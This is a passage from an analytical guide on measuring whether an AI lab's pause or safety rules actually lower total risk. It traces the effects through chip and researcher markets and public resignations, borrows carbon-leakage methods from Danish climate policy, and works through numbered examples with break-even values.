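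Comparing labs provides a further check. Labs whose software already runs on the freed chips should expand first, and labs in the same region may benefit most from a freed power connection. If labs that can't use the chips expand just as much straight away, a general rise in supply is a more likely explanation. Those labs may still gain indirectly later, as other labs give up different chips.

As in any event study, the evaluator has to allow for early leaks. One-year contract prices are a better indicator than on-demand prices, which may not move for months. For on-demand chips, SemiAnalysis recommends tracking the share in use instead of the price. The evaluator should repeat the measurements after one month, six months and two years. The early results will mostly show who was waiting for chips, and only the later ones can show whether suppliers built less.

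## Trace the effect through the market for researchers

When a lab pauses or tightens its rules, it can lose people as well as free up chips. Chips go to whoever rents them, but researchers choose an employer partly by what they think of it, and they take what they know with them. An evaluator should measure these effects on staff separately, because they can push total risk in different directions:

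| Effect | What happens | What it may do to risk | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Careful researchers join the lab that adopts the measure | Lowers it there, raises it at the labs they left | Each new hire's last job |
| Departure | People who find the measure too strict, or too weak, leave | Depends on where they go | Each leaver's next job |
| Pay | More hiring raises what every employer must pay, and dismissals lower it | Depends on which employers can't keep up | Pay offers by speciality |
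| Knowledge | Leavers take methods to their new employer | Improves rivals' safety, their capabilities or both | Methods that appear at a lab soon after someone arrives |

A lab that pauses partly controls the size of these effects. If it moves capability researchers to alignment work, as Irving proposes, few of them enter the job market. If it dismisses them, rivals can hire them, probably at lower pay than before.

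### When careful people gather in one lab

Suppose labs A and B each employ 20 careful researchers, and a lab's risk index is 200 divided by that number. Each index is then 10. Lab A adopts a strict testing rule, and 10 careful researchers move there from B. A's index falls to 6.7, but B's rises to 20, so the total rises from 20 to 26.7 even though no careful researcher has left the industry. The total rises because the 10 who moved reduce risk less at A, where they join 20 others, than they did at B, where they worked with 10.

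This result depends on the shape of the curve. If every careful researcher lowered a lab's risk by the same amount, the moves would cancel out. Concentration could even help if safety work needs a large team, or if staff can block a dangerous release only when enough of them object. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the recruits were preventing in their old jobs before treating a careful lab's recruitment as a benefit.

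Safety researchers who leave a lab may have been preventing little harm there. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic that month. In his resignation statement, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, Leike complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. If Anthropic gave him more compute, the move may have increased total safety research, even though OpenAI lost a prominent advocate for it.

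Public data on staff moves are limited and old. The venture-capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of its staff over two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Both findings fit the idea that a reputation for safety attracts people. But Anthropic was also growing fast, and SignalFire did not separate careful engineers from the rest.

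Counts of moves can also miss what researchers came to think of the labs they worked for. According to Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. A database would record a gain for Anthropic and then an ordinary departure, but not that Coxon left alarmed by what both labs were doing.

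Researchers who change labs also take unwritten knowledge with them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, note that scientific techniques often stay partly unwritten long after their discovery and pass between members of close research teams. A researcher who leaves a careful lab might teach a rival how to test for deception or how to train a stronger model, and probably can't avoid doing some of both. The evaluator can list the methods that researcher worked on and check whether they appear in the new employer's papers and system cards earlier than in those of similar labs that hired nobody from the team.

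### Why part of a safety budget becomes higher pay

A lab that doubles its spending on safety research doesn't necessarily get twice as much research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, studied the same problem in US government funding. Most research and development spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists barely responds to pay in the short run, so some of the extra money raises the wages of people who would have been doing research anyway. Using survey data on earnings, Goolsbee found that federal spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

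Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, so an evaluator can correct them by dividing by 1.3 to 1.5. If a lab expects a $1 billion safety budget to buy 1,000 researcher-years, the corrected estimate is about 670 to 770. The correction is based on twentieth-century American science, so it is only a rough guide to AI.

The effect on the whole field can be much smaller than the lab's own hiring suggests. Suppose 1,000 people can do this research, each earning $1 million a year. A lab adds $300 million for safety while all other employers keep their budgets fixed. As with chips, the result depends on the elasticity of supply, which here means how much the number of researchers changes with pay.

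| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Researchers the programme hires | Taken from other employers | New to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 231 | 231 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 252 | 161 | 91 |
| 2 | 9% | 275 | 84 | 191 |

In the middle row, the lab could truthfully announce 252 new safety researchers, although the field has grown by only 91. The other 161 used to work elsewhere, and the effect on risk depends on what they did there. If they were training more powerful models at rival labs, the budget has slowed that work as well as paying for safety. If they were testing models for a government or a charity, the budget has weakened an outside check on the labs.

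The second outcome seems more likely than the table's fixed budgets imply, because rich labs can raise pay to keep their staff and public institutes usually can't. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed this and said the largest offers were for a few senior roles. Most outside evaluators couldn't match even much smaller offers.

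Pay rises spread only among workers with similar skills. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on Goolsbee's findings, notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the pay rises because their work had little to do with defence. Computer manufacturers, even those that received no federal money, had to pay their electrical engineers more. Safety and capability researchers at AI labs often have the same training, so a large safety budget should make capability research more expensive too. It would probably have less effect on the pay of lawyers who draft safety policies.

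*Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) criticised American policy for subsidising the demand for scientists without checking that universities would train more of them. An AI lab could similarly spend part of its safety budget on training programmes. These take months or years to produce experienced researchers, whereas an existing software engineer may be able to retrain sooner. Either route would make the supply of researchers more elastic and leave more of them for everyone else.

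AI systems that do research could matter more than both. METR has attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If AI can also do safety research, a lab can expand that research by buying compute, so its spending would raise researchers' pay less and chip prices more. The best human researchers might still earn more, because each could direct more AI agents.

### Is a resigning employee simply replaced?

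In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) claims that talented engineers are queuing to join Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On this view, if someone worried about existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity) turns down an alignment job, somebody equally good who doesn't care about that risk will take it. Halberstadt also thinks a boycott wouldn't slow OpenAI at all.

The lab's direct loss depends on how long the post stays empty and how much less productive the successor is. Suppose a researcher would have stayed another 36 months, the lab takes four months to fill the post, and the successor is 90 per cent as productive. The lab loses four months of work and then a tenth of the remaining 32, for a total of 7.2 months, so it replaces 80 per cent of the work the researcher would have done.

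When a researcher resigns and the lab hires a replacement from a rival, the rival has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third lab. The chain ends only when someone who wasn't doing frontier research takes a job or a lab leaves a post empty. An evaluator who looked only at the first lab could conclude that the resignation had no effect even if it left the industry with one fewer researcher.

RationalElf, a commenter on Halberstadt's post, doubts that successors are always as good, saying that alignment positions at top labs sometimes go unfilled or go to noticeably weaker candidates. RationalElf bases this partly on knowing people in such jobs, some of whom are unreliable or have long unproductive periods. Halberstadt replies that the gap matters only if the person deciding would be much better than the next candidate, and that this is unlikely when the jobs pay so well. Neither offers data.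 A lab could check this for its own positions with records of how long each stayed open and how interviewers scored the first and second choices.

RationalElf also objects that if equally good people will do the job, worried researchers are free to do something more useful elsewhere, such as working at METR, which struggles to hire too. The value of such a move also depends on who would otherwise have filled the outside job. Suppose a researcher's safety work is worth 10 at the lab and a successor's would be worth 8, so leaving loses 2. At an outside evaluator, the researcher's work is worth 5. The move gains 3 overall if the evaluator would otherwise have left the post empty, but loses 1 if it would have hired someone whose work was worth 4.

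Halberstadt's best argument is that an equally able successor may work on different problems. A researcher worried about superintelligence might study whether a safety method will keep working as models improve, while a successor might help get the current model ready for release. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 worry about catastrophe. If 20 of them resign and only a tenth of their replacements share the worry, the team is back to 100 people but only 12 of them are worried.

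Whether that matters depends partly on how the remaining staff use their influence. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) includes a fallback, Plan C, that needs the best possible alignment teams inside the leading labs. Halberstadt adds that insiders can affect decisions and later resign together over a line they have publicly promised not to cross. RationalElf thinks most people on alignment teams don't speak up loudly, but that some of those who speak up have a huge impact.

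In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) asks safety-minded staff to leave the labs. Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that the labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio also offers them a destination, the non-profit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026. As LawZero's founder, Bengio benefits if researchers take this advice, but the new money makes it easier for those who leave to continue safety research.

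Bengio rejects the argument that each lab must win because its rivals are worse. Halberstadt accepts a version of it for alignment staff but not for people who build more capable models, and admits having no clear-cut reason for the distinction. The replacement calculation measures only how much work a resignation removes, so the evaluator still has to judge whether that work was reducing risk or adding to it.

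Staff can also gain influence without leaving. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 Google DeepMind employees in London will soon vote on a union. Organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, including work on some military technology. If they win it, employees could refuse to work on a project without giving up their jobs. The lab might still assign somebody else, so an evaluator would need to check whether any refused project slowed down or changed.

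### What followed one resignation

Leaving can also be a signal to the public. In SURA, as Buterin describes it, people who leave explain their concerns to the media and governments. Mowshowitz thinks such resignations obviously work. Coxon's resignation is the best recent test because it drew more attention than any before it.

Coxon announced the resignation in September 2026, warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed and said the company had no plan yet. Coxon left two months before an equity grant was due to vest (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), and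 giving up that money made the warning harder to dismiss as self-interest.

On 12 September, three days after the posts went viral, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which included the commitment on outside evaluators. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Altman and Elon Musk also appeared to support slowing down. President Trump rejected the idea because it would help China catch up, and the Chinese foreign ministry called the warnings fearmongering. The White House Accord followed at the end of the month.

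An evaluator can't credit Coxon with all of this. Amodei had probably been considering a three-part plan for longer than three days, so the resignation may have changed its timing more than its content. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that the chief executives' own statements further increased public attention, so a graph of news coverage mixes the resignation's effect with theirs. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that many earlier warnings had gone largely unnoticed outside the field. By September, a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and a breakthrough in mathematics had made more people ready to listen.

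If Lambert is right, another event might have set off a similar reaction a few weeks later, and the next resignation could attract much less attention. People discuss the Coxon case because it spread, so studying it alone would overstate the average effect. The evaluator should list every public resignation over safety since 2024, including the OpenAI ones, and record what the lab, its rivals and legislators did in the following weeks. One success among many failures could still justify resigning, but the average gives a better idea of what to expect from the next resignation.

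Even a full list would miss people who left quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after gradually losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement at the time barred former employees from criticising the company. Huxiu, drawing on a *New York Magazine* article about eight former lab employees, says that companies may still make departing employees choose between speaking freely and keeping equity they have already earned. The eight left for different reasons, including military work and a belief that outsiders could better study AI's effect on jobs, so an evaluator shouldn't count every departure as a protest about safety.

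### When a star researcher suddenly disappears

To measure what a departing researcher contributed to colleagues, an evaluator needs departures unrelated to how the work was going. Azoulay and colleagues used sudden deaths. From more than 10,000 elite life scientists, they identified 248 who had died while still active, then excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. The remaining 112 had worked with an average of 47 co-authors each.

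They compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had survived. The two groups had followed the same publication trends before the death. Afterwards, the bereaved co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. For 47 co-authors with average output, the loss equals the work of roughly two to four scientists, on top of the star's own lost output.

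The pattern suggests that colleagues had lost a source of ideas. Those who worked on topics close to the star's suffered most, while co-authors of stars who had good connections to funders did no worse than others. MIT News reports that the decline took several years to appear, and that other groups might slowly expand to replace the lost one. The effect on the whole field could therefore be smaller than on the star's circle.

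A lab could run a similar study on researchers who left because of illness or a refused visa. It would compare the output of their close collaborators with that of matched colleagues whose collaborators stayed, measuring output by experiments completed or code that other teams adopted. Published papers would be a poor measure because labs keep much of their best work private.

Ordinary resignations would bias the result. People often leave when a project is failing, which would make their departure look more damaging than it was. Researchers who resign, unlike those who die, can also recruit old teammates to a rival lab or keep advising them. And if the damage again takes years to appear, a study that stops after six months will detect almost none of it.

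### When many new researchers arrive

A second study shows what happens in places that gain people. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians in subjects where Soviet mathematics was strong, such as differential equations, with those in subjects where it was weaker, such as statistics.

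After 1992, American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the newcomers published less and wrote fewer outstanding papers. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or to stop publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of mathematics in America. Universities had a limited number of posts, so when one mathematician got a post, another could lose out.

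At an AI lab, the limit might be compute. Suppose a lab pauses and 100 of its researchers join a rival that already employs 1,000. If the newcomers are as productive as they were before, but the existing staff each lose 4 per cent of their output because they have fewer chips to use, the rival gains the work of only 60 people, or 60 per cent of the research the newcomers did at their old lab.

An evaluator could test this after a lab closes, pauses or lays off many people at once. They could compare specialities at the receiving labs, such as reinforcement learning, if many newcomers work on it, and chip design, if few do. Soviet mathematicians had specialised long before they knew they could emigrate, but AI labs choose whom to hire and usually hire most in areas they already plan to expand. Existing staff in those areas would have become more productive anyway, which would hide some of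 the displacement.

If the newcomers use so much compute that the comparison group, the chip designers, also gets less, both groups will produce less and the difference between them will understate the harm. The lab's records of how much compute each team requested and received, before and after the newcomers arrived, would show whether this happened.

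## Combine the channels into one estimate

When a lab pauses, some of its chips, customers and staff end up at rivals, and the rivals may also change their own plans. An evaluator who has estimated these effects separately then has to add them up in one unit without counting anything twice. The example below does this for an imaginary pause, using only assumed inputs chosen to make the method easy to follow.

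### A pause at one of three labs

Labs A, B and C each use 100 units of compute a year for capability research. Lab A cuts its use to 50 units, moves 30 of the freed units to safety research and stops renting the other 20. Other companies rent 12 of those 20 units, including 6 that B and C use for capability research.

Lab A's models then fall behind, and some of its customers leave. Suppose they bring B and C an extra $400 million a year, and the two labs spend a fifth of it, $80 million, on research. If a unit costs $20 million, that pays for 4 more units. Some of A's researchers leave too. Suppose their knowledge makes research at B and C 1.5 per cent more productive. Across 200 units, that is equivalent to 3 more.

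| | Capability research, units a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's cut | −50 | Assumed |
| Freed chips used in rivals' research | +6 | Assumed |
| Rivals' research paid for by lost customers | +4 | Assumed |
| Departing staff | +3 | Assumed |
| Subtotal | −37 | Calculated |
| If B and C each cut research by 10% | −20, for a total of −57 | Assumed |
| If B and C each speed up by 10% | +20, for a total of −17 | Assumed |

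The three market channels offset 13 of the 50 units, a leakage rate of 26 per cent. The rivals' own decisions matter more, because a change of only 10 per cent in either direction amounts to 20 units. With a change of that size, leakage is −14 per cent if B and C slow down and 66 per cent if they speed up.

The pause achieves nothing if B and C each speed up by 37 ÷ 200 = 18.5 per cent. A response of that size is plausible, although the rivals in Gan's model slow down instead of speeding up. Their research falls by 8 per cent when one lab drops to a fifth of its usual level and by 30 per cent when it almost stops.

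### Count each change once

The 6 units and the 4 units may overlap. If B uses revenue from its new customers to rent A's old chips, the same units are counted in both rows. With complete overlap, the rivals gain 9 units instead of 13, and the subtotal is −41.

An evaluator who has data on the rivals' total can make a larger error by counting some channels twice. Suppose B and C speed up by 10 per cent, and their recorded capability research rises from 200 to 230 units. The increase of 30 already includes the freed chips, the research paid for by new customers and the decision to speed up. It leaves out only the 3 units for staff, because better knowledge doesn't show up as compute. The total is −50 + 30 + 3 = −17. Adding the chips and customers again would give −7.

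An evaluator can also double-count effects when using a structural model. If the model predicts rivals' research after customers have moved, its estimate already includes the customer channel. Gan's estimate of the risk when one lab holds back already includes the rivals' slowdown, so the evaluator shouldn't subtract anything more for it. But no chips or customers move between labs in that model, so the evaluator still has to add those channels.

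Some causes multiply each other, and then even a careful list adds up to too much. For the two causes of racing in Gan's model, removing either one alone lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 or 42 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 69, not 105. Gan therefore averages over the two possible orders:

| Cause removed | If removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
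| Contest for the prize | 63 | 27 | 45 |
| Hazard that labs ignore | 42 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | | | 69 |

The averages sum to the total, but they are only a fair way to divide it. A government that plans to remove just one cause needs the figure for removing that cause first, with the others still in place.

The evaluator also can't add effects measured in different units. If A's former customers cause five additional serious incidents a year with B's and C's models, the evaluator should record that harm separately from the −37 units of compute until they can convert both into risk.

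### Weight each lab's research by its risk

The same amount of compute can carry very different risks. In Gan's model, when labs put 95 per cent of their compute into capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 44 per cent if safety research is twice as productive as in the baseline, but 89 per cent if it is a quarter less productive.

A simple conversion multiplies each lab's research by its risk per unit. Suppose this is 1 for A and B but 3 for C, which has much weaker safeguards. B and C both speed up by 10 per cent and share the market effects equally:

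| Lab | Research before | Research after | Risk per unit | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 116.5 | 1 | 100 | 116.5 |
| C | 100 | 116.5 | 3 | 300 | 349.5 |
| Total | 300 | 283 | | 500 | 516 |

Research falls by 6 per cent, but risk rises by 3 per cent. The result depends heavily on which rival grows. Risk would fall to 483 if B did all 33 of the extra units, but rise to 549 if C did them all.

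The weights can change too. Lab A moved 30 units to safety research, which may make its remaining work safer. A would have to lower its own risk per unit by 32 per cent to cancel the 16-point rise. If A published its methods and C used them, a fall of about 5 per cent in C's risk per unit would be enough, because C carries most of the risk.

Outside tests of safeguards are one source for these weights, but each weight has to match the harm being estimated. How often a model refuses to help attackers is weak evidence about whether it might escape its developer's control. The method also treats every unit of compute at a lab as equally dangerous. If most of the danger comes from whichever lab first builds a particular kind of model, the evaluator needs to estimate which lab will build it first, and when, instead of adding up compute.

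### Wait until rivals have reacted

Suppose that for six months after lab A's cut nothing leaks. The market effects then begin, and after a year B and C each speed up by 30 per cent. If A keeps up its restraint, the results are:

| Period | Effect in that period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | −25 | −25 |
| Next six months | −18.5 | −43.5 |
| Second year | +23 | −20.5 |
| Third year | +23 | +2.5 |

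An evaluator who stopped after a year would report a clear success, though by the third year the pause has increased total research. Such delays are plausible because rivals may see a lab's internal progress only when it deploys a model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. The evaluation period should therefore be long enough for rivals to notice the pause, change their plans and carry them out.

Climate economists have met the same problem with *carbon leakage*, the rise in emissions elsewhere when a country or region restricts its own. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of schemes in which companies must hold tradable permits for their emissions. The observational studies found no statistically significant effect on international trade, but they found that companies moved investment to places without such schemes. Most of the trade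 studies covered the early years of the European Union's scheme, when the most exposed industries received many permits free. A factory built abroad today may not affect trade figures for years, but investment itself can move sooner. In China's pilot schemes, researchers found that it had moved within about three years, at an average price of only $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

### How Denmark reports carbon leakage

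Denmark offers a good model for reporting an uncertain leakage rate. The Expert Group for a Green Tax Reform (2024), a panel of economists and business experts, studied a tax on greenhouse gases from Danish farms. If the tax makes Danish milk and pork dearer, foreign farms may produce more. The group estimated leakage in 2030 for a tax of 750 kroner (about €100) per tonne, changing one assumption at a time:

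| Step | What the calculation assumes | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danish farms cut emissions only by producing less, and foreign farms replace everything | 100% |
| 2 | Farms also use technical measures, such as feed additives for cattle, and change how they use land | 52% |
| 3 | Workers and capital move between industries | 37% |
| 4a | As step 3, but foreign farms emit more per unit than Danish ones | 44% |
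| 4b | As step 3, but foreign farms emit 42% less per unit | 22% |
| 5 | An economy-wide model, with binding emission limits in the EU | 21% |

The group reported a range of 21 to 44 per cent. At those rates, a fall of 3.2 million tonnes in Danish emissions would reduce the world total by 1.8 to 2.5 million tonnes. Because the table shows every step, a reader who disagrees with one assumption can see roughly how much it matters. The economy-wide model in step 5 replaces the earlier calculation instead of adding to it, which avoids double counting.

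Step 2 has a direct parallel in AI. A farmer who uses a feed additive sells as much milk as before, so foreign farms have no lost supply to replace. Similarly, a lab that makes its models safer without restricting them doesn't drive customers to its rivals.

Steps 4a and 4b serve the same purpose as the risk weights for labs B and C, and they show how hard it can be to agree on such weights. The group cites one study that ranks Danish farming among the most climate-friendly in the EU and another that ranks it among the least. Only the second study counts forest cleared abroad to grow animal feed. Two evaluators could disagree just as sharply about a rival lab if only one counted what other people do with its downloadable models.

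The group also gave a range for each policy it considered. One alternative combined a much lower tax on livestock with large subsidies for new technology. Danish emissions would fall by only 2.4 million tonnes, but leakage would be 4 to 12 per cent, so world emissions would fall by 2.1 to 2.3 million tonnes. This policy might reduce world emissions as much as the high tax, and its effect depends less on what happens abroad. But it would cost society nearly four times as much per tonne, and some of the technology might not be ready by 2030.

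The group named the three assumptions that matter most: how much foreign farms emit per unit of output, what climate policies other countries follow, and which countries take over the production. The AI equivalents are rivals' safeguards, the rules that bind rivals, and which rival takes up the activity.

Policies elsewhere can largely determine the result. *Carbon Leakage in a Small Open Economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimated leakage of about 70 per cent for a carbon tax on the whole Danish economy, but only about 20 per cent without international climate policies. Most of the difference comes from the EU's cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry, because permits that Danish companies no longer need can let others emit more. The Expert Group used a later version of this work for step 3 and compared its own range with other estimates for Danish farming,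 which ran from 21 to 85 per cent.

Estimates for emissions trading vary even more. Chen and colleagues found modelled leakage rates from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27. Rates were about 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10 per cent of world emissions that a scheme covered, and 17 points lower in models of the whole economy than in narrower ones. The mean is close to the 26 per cent in the lab example only by coincidence, and no carbon figure can substitute for a leakage rate in AI. But the spread is a good reason to state the method with every estimate.

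### Present the range, the break-even values and the evidence

A report on lab A's pause could put everything a reader needs to challenge the result into one table. The central case assumes that B and C don't change their own plans, share the market effects equally and carry a risk per unit of 1 and 3. The break-even columns show how far each input would have to move, with the others held at their central values, before the pause had no effect:

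| Input | Central value | Assumed range | Research unchanged at | Risk unchanged at | Evidence that exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' own change in research | 0% | −10% to +10% | +18.5% | +6% | Models and a game with volunteers |
| Freed chips in rivals' research | 6 units | 2 to 10 | 43, but A freed only 20 | 18 | One large transfer between labs |
| Research paid for by lost customers | 4 units | 1 to 7 | 41 | 16 | Demand estimates, mostly for software developers |
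| Departing staff | 3 units | 1 to 5 | 40 | 15 | Studies of other scientists |
| Lab C's risk per unit | 3 | 1 to 5 | Not applicable | 6.7 | Tests of some safeguards |

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, calls a break-even figure a *switching value* and pairs it with sensitivity analysis. Switching values are especially useful when nobody knows an input well, because a reader can often judge whether it is above or below 18.5 per cent without being able to estimate it. They can also show that some inputs cannot change the conclusion. For example, total research would still fall even if rivals used every freed chip for capability research.

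The last column is a rough evidence grade. A stricter version would mark each input as observed at the labs, observed in another market, produced by a model, or assumed. Gan similarly separates assumed numbers from fitted ones. Fitted numbers can look precise even though nobody measured them. Chen and colleagues excluded observational studies with a medium or high risk of bias, but they couldn't grade the modelling studies in the same way because no standard method exists. Evaluators of AI safety measures have the same difficulty with most predictions of how rivals will respond.

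Research falls by 66 units if all four inputs that affect the amount of research are at the favourable end of their ranges, and by 8 if all are at the unfavourable end. Either extreme is unlikely if the errors in the inputs are independent. An evaluator can then square the four half-widths (20, 4, 3 and 2 units), add the squares and take the square root to get a combined half-width of about 21. This puts the fall at 37 ± 21 units, or between 16 and 58. The wider range of 8 to 66 is safer if the errors may be related. For example, if customers find the labs' models easy to swap, A may lose more customers and its rivals may also have more to gain by speeding up.

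Changing one input at a time can also miss a reversal. The next table shows the change in risk when two inputs vary together:

| Rivals' own response | C as safe as A | C's risk per unit is 3 | C's risk per unit is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cuts research by 10% | −57 | −64 | −71 |
| No change | −37 | −24 | −11 |
| Each speeds up by 10% | −17 | +16 | +49 |

The pause still lowers risk if rivals speed up but C is as safe as A, or if C's risk per unit is 3 but rivals don't respond. It raises risk if rivals speed up and C's risk per unit is 3. If C joins the pause instead, its higher risk per unit makes the pause more valuable, because each unit of research C gives up removes more risk.

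Halving the uncertainty about rivals' decisions would narrow the range from ± 21 to ± 11, while halving the uncertainty about chips, customers and staff would narrow it only to ± 20. The most valuable evidence to collect next is therefore a verified record of capability research at B and C, compared with what they had planned before the pause.

The report should state in advance what figure in that record would reverse its verdict. In the central case, the pause stops reducing risk once rivals choose to speed up by 6 per cent, or 12 units. But the record would also include 10 units from freed chips and new customers, so the threshold is 22 units above plan, or 11 per cent. An evaluator who used 6 per cent as the threshold could declare the pause a failure while it was still reducing risk.
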